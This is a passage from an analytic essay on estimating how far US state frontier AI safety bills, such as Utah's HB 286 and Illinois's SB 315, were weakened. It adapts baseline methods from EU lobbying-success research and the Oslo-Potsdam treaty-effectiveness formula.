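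In January 2026, Republican representative Doug Fiefia sponsored a Utah bill on AI transparency. The committee recommended a substitute text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), that resembles SB 53. It would have required developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety plan and to report incidents within 15 days. It capped fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It went beyond SB 53 by requiring child protection plans from the operators of large chatbots, and by counting the theft of a model as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. It did not require outside audits.

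The committee voted 8 to 0 on 27 January (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On 12 February, the White House sent Utah's Senate majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which called the bill "unfixable", gave no reasons and requested no changes. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published three days later, officials had already spent two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill, and a source said one official had told Fiefia that nothing he could do would make the official happy. Taken literally, this means that the White House's m was no higher than q, and no frontier AI bill of any strength would have satisfied it.

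Threats are bargaining moves too, as Hochul's "take it or leave it" offer turned out to be, so it helps to look at what the same people accepted elsewhere. In April, a second report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), described bills in Nebraska and Tennessee that began as transparency measures like California's before legislators narrowed them to chatbots. The Tennessee sponsor said he amended his bill at the White House's suggestion. In Utah, a separate bill by Fiefia on companion chatbots passed the House while HB 286 waited. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Republican leaders objected to regulating the development of AI, and that House Speaker Mike Schultz mentioned national security. "Unfixable" was therefore probably close to the truth for duties on frontier developers but not for rules on chatbots, a difference that a single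 score for HB 286 would hide.

The White House has no vote in Utah, so the limit on what could pass depended on state officials. Governor Spencer Cox probably wasn't the obstacle, since he said that month that regulation should be left to the states, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, days after the memo. But FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates the circling to 5 February, a week before the memo. Private pressure from the White House may have caused it, since that seems to have begun around the start of the month. House leaders may also have had their own doubts, in which case the bill could have stalled without the memo.

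Fiefia's account changed over the year. In February he told KUER that he saw the memo as the start of a "future partnership". By late March, in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), he blamed it for the lack of a vote. In December, Keith reported that he had withdrawn the bill and planned to bring it back. These accounts may all be partly true, but a sponsor who needs his colleagues' votes next year has a reason to blame Washington. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, a release promoting the bill, put support among Utah voters at 90%. Even if that figure is right, voters could not pass or block the bill.

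Veto messages have a similar weakness, because they explain why the governor rejected one bill but seldom commit the governor to signing another. The best check is the next bill the governor signs on the same subject. SB 53 provides that check for Newsom's complaint about SB 1047's scope.

### What other legislatures passed

Illinois enacted the audits that sponsors in California and New York had given up. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors check whether a company follows its safety framework. The state receives the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary.

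CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, kept the audits after legislators looked into whether enough firms could do them. But the sponsors conceded a one-year delay, from 2027 to 2028, and a clause stating that the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

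SB 315 is stronger evidence about preferences than its resemblance to earlier laws suggests. SB 53 and the RAISE Act had already raised q, which should have lowered the ceiling. If the RAISE Act is at 50 on the illustrative scale and SB 315 is at 55, everyone who could have blocked SB 315 had an m of at least 52.5. Newsom signed SB 53, which is at 45, when q was 20, and this shows only that his m was at least 32.5. Illinois politicians may have wanted stronger rules, or audits may have seemed a small extra burden once companies had to publish frameworks. The second explanation would again mean that one scale is too simple.

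It is harder to say whether SB 53 could have kept its audits in September 2025. The July version would have required them only from 2030, two years later than Illinois does, and the main companies affected are the same. But Illinois acted after months of alarming news. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Didech referred at the signing to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had considered too dangerous to release publicly. Newsom also governs the state where many of these companies are based. I think the Illinois law raises the probability that the audits were attainable, but not above 50%.

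WTOP News also reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. The final text requires none, so an analyst who relied on the article would overestimate what legislators won there.

Comparisons work best between legislatures with similar politics. California had already passed most of HB 286's provisions, but that is weak evidence of what Utah could have passed. Nebraska and Tennessee, where Republican sponsors faced the same White House, are much better comparisons.

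### Ways to get the ceiling wrong

A final law is only a lower limit on the strongest text that could have passed. Some people argue that it must be the strongest because it passed, but that would make dilution zero for every law, even when sponsors dropped audits and got nothing in return. A committee-approved draft is no safer as an estimate, because bodies that have not yet voted may reject it. The July version of SB 53 had passed a committee, but neither the Assembly nor the governor had approved it.

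Hindsight makes failures look inevitable. In late January 2026, HB 286 seemed to be in good shape. The committee had just backed it unanimously, and President Trump's executive order of the previous month exempted child safety from its plan to override state laws and named only Colorado as a target. An analyst who now puts the ceiling near zero may be right, but that doesn't mean Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, ought to have known. The ceiling depends on people's real preferences, and he can fairly be judged only on what he could have learned about them in time.

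Political opinion also changes, so an estimate of the ceiling should carry a date, normally the last day on which the text could still change. Later events count only if they show what people already wanted on that date. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reports that Cox was calling for mandatory safety reports by September, which partly meets that test because he had defended state regulation in February. In December, Fiefia said that Utah legislators were considering compulsory audits, which HB 286 had not attempted, but this doesn't meet the test. Opinion in Congress shifted similarly during the summer's AI incidents. None of these changes shows that a stronger bill could have passed in Utah in February.

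### A range with probabilities

Since the evidence seldom settles on one figure, it is better to give several possible ceilings, each with a probability. Suppose that the final law scores 40, having no law scores 10, and the ceiling was equally likely to have been 40 or 50. Dilution is zero in the first case and 25% in the second, so

expected dilution = 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 25% = 12.5%

The analyst should publish the range of 0% to 25% along with the 12.5% average, because the law was not diluted by 12.5% in either case. Averaging the ceilings first, to get 45, would give 5/35, or 14.3%, which is less meaningful.

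New evidence changes the probabilities. Suppose a near-unanimous vote is twice as likely if the ceiling was 50 as if it was 40. After such a vote, the probability that the ceiling was 50 rises from a half to two-thirds, and expected dilution rises to 16.7%. Readers may dispute the judgement that the vote is twice as likely, but they can see it and substitute their own.

The same method works for a single provision. On the illustrative scale, SB 53 scores 45 and no law scores 20. If audits were worth another 10 points, the bill with audits would score 55, or 35 points above no law. If they also had a one-in-three chance of surviving until Newsom's signature, the expected dilution from losing them would be one-third of 10/35, or about 9.5%, compared with 37.5% against the July version.

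Average dilution can't be calculated as a percentage when the ceiling may have been no higher than q. Suppose there was a 70% chance that no version of HB 286 could have passed, and a 30% chance that a version with only the child protection plan could have, for a gain of 5 points. Dilution is undefined in the first case and 100% in the second, so the two can't be averaged. The expected loss in points can still be calculated, and is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5.

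## How studies of lobbying and treaties chose their baselines

Political scientists who study lobbying need a baseline to judge whether a group got what it wanted from a law, and those who study treaties need one to judge how much a treaty achieved. In both fields, some concluded that they had to estimate what would have happened without the law or treaty. Others doubted that anyone could estimate this reliably.

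### Nearness and gain

The simplest way to score a lobby group is to measure how far the final law is from what the group wanted. If x is the group's ideal position on a scale from 0 to 100 and O is the outcome, then

distance = |x − O|

and a smaller distance means more success. In the running example, having no law scores 10 and the final law scores 40. An advocate whose ideal is 100 ends up 60 points away. A company that wanted no new duties, and so has an ideal of 10, ends up only 30 points away. By this measure the company did better, although the law moved 30 points towards the advocate and 30 points away from the company.

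Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, correct for this by including the reversion point, R:

success = |x − R| − |x − O|

This is how far the group would have been from its ideal if the bill had failed, minus how far it is from its ideal under the actual law. The advocate scores 90 − 60 = 30, and the company scores 0 − 30 = −30. The advocate is still 60 points short of its ideal, but 30 points better off than with no law.

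The same three researchers had compared several such measures in *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, using simulations and data from INTEREURO, a research project on lobbying in the EU. They found that assessments of success depend more on whether a measure includes the reversion point than on how it does so. Squaring the distances, for example, gives almost the same scores as the formula above (a correlation of 0.97).

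Turning the difference into a fraction changes individual scores more. Dür and colleagues use this version as a check:

(success + 100) / (distance + 100)

The advocate scores 130/160, or 0.81. A group whose ideal is 25 gained nothing, because the final law is as far from its ideal as no law would be, but it scores higher, at 100/115, or 0.87, because the fraction depends on nearness as well as gain. Dür and colleagues still reached substantially the same conclusions with either version, because they were comparing averages over hundreds of groups. An analyst judging one group's success on one AI bill can't rely on such differences averaging out.

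### One law, three reference points

Any text can be used as R in the formula. Vannoni and Dür (2017) point out in *Studying Preference Attainment Using Spatial Models* that two earlier studies of lobbying used the government's or the European Commission's initial proposal as the starting point. This is close to using the first introduced draft as the baseline. In the running example, the first draft scores 90 and the attainable text scores 50.

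| Text in the place of R | Advocate (ideal 100) | Company (ideal 10) |
|---|---|---|
| First draft (90) | −50 | +50 |
| Attainable text (50) | −10 | +10 |
| No law (10) | +30 | −30 |

A researcher would conclude that industry won if they measured from the first draft, but that it lost if they measured from the reversion point. Dür and colleagues chose the reversion point to assess success across the whole legislative process. That choice suits their question, but it means a group whose ideal is the reversion point can never score above zero, however well it lobbies. In their data, 228 business actors (36%) were in this position. The main results held when the researchers left out all such groups.

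The side effect matters more for a single bill. On 18 of the 112 issues in the INTEREURO data, the outcome was the reversion point, so every group scored zero. SB 1047 would be another such case. Opponents who wanted no frontier AI law got that outcome after both houses had passed the bill, but they would score zero under the formula. To measure what they won, an analyst would have to replace R with the passed bill.

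The position of R also depends on what the scale measures. In a tobacco example, Vannoni and Dür note that the reference point would have been much closer to the industry's preferences if they had counted only the degree of EU intervention. Similarly, California's Labor Code already protected some whistleblowers before SB 53, so R would be higher on a scale of whistleblower protection than on a scale of duties to publish safety plans.

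### When business loses

INTEREURO's interviewers found the reversion point by asking Commission officials where policy would end up if the EU institutions failed to agree. The officials nearly always named the existing policy, except where a law was about to expire. The data cover 1,043 lobbyists, 651 of them businesses or business associations.

One issue was tyre noise. Tyre and car manufacturers opposed tighter limits, which put them at 0, the same position as the reversion point. Environmental groups wanted a limit of 71 decibels for all passenger cars, which put them at 100. The final limits were between 70 and 74 decibels, depending on the tyre's width, and the official placed this outcome at 75. The manufacturers therefore lost 75 points and the environmental groups gained the same number.

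Averages for all issues show the same pattern. Dür and colleagues counted a gain or loss only if it exceeded five points.

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Share that gained | 39% | 65% |
| Share that lost | 44% | 12% |
| Average success, high conflict between groups | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Average success, low conflict | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Average success, Parliament an equal lawmaker | −2.6 | 30.8 |
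| Average success, Parliament mostly only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Business groups' positions were typically closer to the final outcome than citizen groups' positions were, so business would have seemed more successful on nearness alone. Including the reversion point reversed that finding. Citizen groups usually wanted more regulation than already existed, and the Commission proposed it. Business groups were mostly defending the existing rules and could at best limit their losses.

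Business still scored about 20 points lower than citizen groups after Dür and colleagues allowed for a group's technical knowledge, its number of allies, its distance from the Commission and several other factors. But the analysis could not distinguish the two groups when there was little conflict or when the Parliament had only a limited role. Neither condition applied to the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which were highly contested and on which the Parliament had equal standing with the governments.

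These results do not show that citizen groups caused the outcomes. They also do not measure any softening before introduction, because their baseline is the Commission's proposal. Nearly all the proposals in the data had received press coverage, and business may do better on laws that nobody reports on.

The findings also apply poorly outside the EU, in the United States. Of the 125 proposals the Commission introduced in 2008, 108 had been completed by the time of the study and only 8 had lapsed or been withdrawn. Dür and colleagues contrast this with American politics, where the existing policy usually survives. Their results therefore offer little guidance on bills like SB 1047 or Utah's HB 286, whose opponents could win by stopping them.

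### The treaty formula

Researchers on treaties have mostly used a fraction. The one that Helm and Sprinz built from Underdal's two measures became part of what researchers call the Oslo-Potsdam solution:

effectiveness = (actual − no-regime) / (collective optimum − no-regime)

A regime is a treaty and the institutions around it. "No-regime" is what would have happened without the regime, and the collective optimum is what a perfect regime would have achieved. The score uses the retained-share formula with the collective optimum as the baseline, so dilution is again 1 minus the score.

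Helm and Sprinz applied the formula to two European agreements on air pollution. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required its signatories to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required that nitrogen oxide emissions in 1994 be no higher than in 1987.

| Reduction in emissions | Sulphur dioxide, 1980–1993 | Nitrogen oxides, 1987–1994 |
|---|---|---|
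| Without the regime (estimate) | 41% | 11% |
| Actual | 49% | 14% |
| Collective optimum (estimate) | 62% | 21% |
| Effectiveness | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Dilution | 61% | 69% |

Scores calculated from the rounded percentages are slightly lower than the published ones, presumably because of the rounding. The percentages cover both signatories and non-signatories, because all of these countries affect the region's air.

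Europe's sulphur emissions fell by 49%, far more than the 30% that signatories of the Helsinki Protocol had promised. Helm and Sprinz estimate that 41 of those 49 points would have come without the regime, and that the regime added 8 points out of a possible 21. Judging the protocol by its own target would make it look like a great success.

The scores for individual countries show how a share can mislead. Portugal's sulphur emissions rose by 13%. They would have risen by 20% without the regime and by 8% at the optimum, so Portugal achieved 7 of a possible 12 percentage points and scored 0.59. Britain cut its emissions by 35%. It would have cut them by 29% without the regime and by 71% at the optimum, so it achieved 6 of a possible 42 points and scored 0.14. The regime changed emissions by about the same number of points in both countries, but Portugal's score is four times as high.

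The choice of standard also mattered in Underdal's analysis of 15 regimes. Helm and Sprinz cite preliminary results in which the average score was 0.69 out of 1 when he measured changes in behaviour, and 0.41 when he measured progress towards the technically best solution.

### How Helm and Sprinz estimated the end points

To estimate the no-regime result for sulphur, research teams in ten countries interviewed at least one senior expert each from government, environmental groups and universities. Helm and Sprinz put the same questions to one expert with long experience of the regime, and averaged the answers when the two sources differed. For nitrogen oxides they had only that one expert, so they advised caution about the nitrogen oxide results.

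The treaty studies calculated the collective optimum from the cost of cutting pollution and the damage pollution does. A country pays the full cost of its own cuts, but much of the benefit goes to its neighbours because wind carries pollution across borders. Acting alone, it cuts emissions until the next cut would cost more than the harm avoided at home. Countries acting together would also count the harm avoided abroad, so they would cut more.

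Suppose the first unit of cuts costs 1, the second costs 2, and so on. Each unit of pollution does 10 in harm, 4 of it at home. Without a treaty, the country cuts 4 units, but the optimum is 10. If a treaty raises the country's cuts to 6 units, the treaty's effectiveness is (6 − 4) / (10 − 4), or 33%.

Nobody had reliable figures for the harm, so Helm and Sprinz worked backwards. In the example, the experts would say that the country would have cut 4 units on its own, and engineering data would show that the fourth unit costs 4. The country must therefore value the harm at home at 4 per unit. If measurements show that 40% of its pollution lands at home, and its neighbours mind pollution equally, the total harm is 10. (Helm and Sprinz estimated each country's valuation separately.)

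Helm and Sprinz also had to assume how harm changes as the air gets cleaner. Their main calculation assumes that each further unit of pollution does more harm than the last, so cuts become less valuable as the air improves. If every unit does the same harm, the optimal reduction rises from 62% to 76% for sulphur and from 21% to 45% for nitrogen oxides, and the effectiveness scores fall to 0.24 and 0.11 respectively. They found this version less realistic, but it lowers the nitrogen score by almost two-thirds with the same treaty, emissions and no-regime estimate.

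Helm and Sprinz's optimum differs somewhat from an advocate's ideal because it counts the cost of cuts and takes as given the value that each government already placed on clean air. An environmental group that thought governments cared too little would set a more demanding optimum. Helm and Sprinz considered using the pollution level below which no significant harm occurs, but argued that eliminating a harm isn't always worth the cost. Their example was a worldwide defence against asteroids, which most people would like in principle but which seems prohibitively expensive.

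### Young's objections and the reply

Oran Young, a leading scholar of international regimes, objected to both end points. Hovi and colleagues set out his case before answering it. Helm and Sprinz had used game theory to define the no-regime result, and Young pointed out that game theory often predicts several possible outcomes. He thought their definition also assumed that countries without a treaty would not cooperate at all, which would exaggerate what treaties achieve. He also objected that it left out forces such as population growth and new technology, which change pollution whatever governments agree.

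Young called the collective optimum "an essentially contested concept" because people could reasonably define it by costs and benefits or by a threshold of environmental harm, and get different answers. He also worried that the formula ignored side effects and the distribution of costs, so a treaty that did more harm than good overall could score well.

Hovi and colleagues replied that the experts knew how much the countries were already cooperating, so their estimates did not assume a world without cooperation. They agreed that no model includes everything, but said Young had offered nothing better. They also conceded that the optimum is contested, but argued that any evaluation needs a normative standard and that the formula works with other standards. Helm and Sprinz had already argued that crediting a treaty with an effect requires an assumption about what would have happened without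 it.

Hovi and colleagues' most useful reply for AI laws is that an imprecise estimate may still show correctly which way effectiveness changed, provided that the error is about the same in both cases. In the running example, suppose that two analysts put the no-law score at 10 and 30. With 100 as the ideal, a law scoring 40 retains 33% for the first analyst and 14% for the second, and a law scoring 45 retains 39% and 21%. The analysts disagree about every percentage but agree that the second law is better. The argument fails if the no-law situation changes between the two cases, as it did in New York when California enacted SB 53.

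Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, saw merit in scoring treaties from 0 to 1 so that they can be compared, but he thought the problems with both end points remained. He also rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) replied in *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* that the approach was imperfect, whereas Young seemed to think it fundamentally flawed. They noted that most other methods, such as tracing how a decision came about, show whether a treaty made a difference but not whether it solved the problem.

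The reply makes a stronger case for the need for end points than for the accuracy of any particular estimate. Anyone who says that a treaty worked, or that an AI bill was watered down, has assumed a baseline, whether or not they write down a number. But Young was right to distrust a single figure. For example, Italy's no-regime result and its optimum for nitrogen were only about one point apart, so an error of one percentage point in its actual emissions would change its score by 1.41, on a scale from 0 to 1.

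### Counting the years

The formula compares results at one moment. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, argued that this leaves out much of what a regime does. He proposed measuring effectiveness over a regime's whole lifetime, including what the parties lose by negotiating slowly and the effects of current policy on later periods.

Delay can reduce a law's benefit more than softer text does. Suppose the attainable text of 50 could have become law at once, but sponsors spend two years bargaining and end up with a law of 40. Over five years, the attainable text would have gained 40 points a year, or 200. The actual law gains 30 points a year for three years, or 90. Dilution is 55% over the five years, compared with 25% at a single moment. Of the 110 points lost, 80 come from the delay and 30 from the softer text.

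This also helps to judge whether sponsors should hold out for a stronger law. If they could have had the law scoring 40 immediately or the law scoring 50 after two years, the weaker law gains more over five years, 150 points against 120. The stronger one catches up only after eight years.

The result also depends on how much weight each year gets. Grundig took no position on the right discount rate, but examined what different rates imply. An advocate who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years would give the early years more weight, which favours a quick, weak law. Grundig also allowed for the possibility that the parties later decide there was no reason to act, in which case the delay did no harm.

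Counting later effects could change the score of SB 53 in particular, because it shaped the RAISE Act and perhaps Illinois's law. An analyst would have to decide how much of those laws' strengths and weaknesses to attribute to California, and that is at least as hard as scoring SB 53 itself.

### What carries over to AI laws

The expert interviews could be applied to AI safety laws with little change. An analyst of SB 53 could ask company staff, legislative staff and safety advocates separately what developers would have done without the law, and publish the spread of their answers as well as the average. Hovi and colleagues also recommend changing as little of history as possible in such thought experiments. For the RAISE Act, that means removing the Act and leaving SB 53 and the companies' promises in place.

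Helm and Sprinz's choice of what to measure carries over less well to AI laws. They chose emissions because these fall between rules on paper, which countries may ignore, and environmental damage, which may appear only years later. AI laws have no equivalent that everyone measures, and counting edited words is no substitute. Better measures would be how many models outside experts tested before release, or how quickly companies reported serious incidents. But a law that improves reporting will also make incidents seem more frequent.

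Hovi and colleagues suggest that interested groups could sometimes agree on an optimum even if they disagree about policy. For instance, industry representatives might accept that avoiding dangerous climate change requires emission cuts of 50–70% but think the cuts aren't worth the cost. Agreeing on an optimum would be harder for AI, since even groups that all want strong regulation disagreed about it during the debate over the FRONTIER Act.

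Calculating the optimum for AI laws is even harder. Helm and Sprinz had cost data for each kind of cut and measurements of where the pollution landed, and could infer how much governments minded it. No agreed estimate of that kind exists for AI risk. One could try to infer the harm from the precautions companies take voluntarily, but that requires knowing what share of the harm from a catastrophe a company would bear. In the pollution example, the country valued the harm at home at 4 per unit. If a company's precautions implied the same figure and it bore 40% of the harm, the total would again be 10 and the optimum 10 units of precaution. If it bore only 1%, the total would be 400 and the optimum 400 units.
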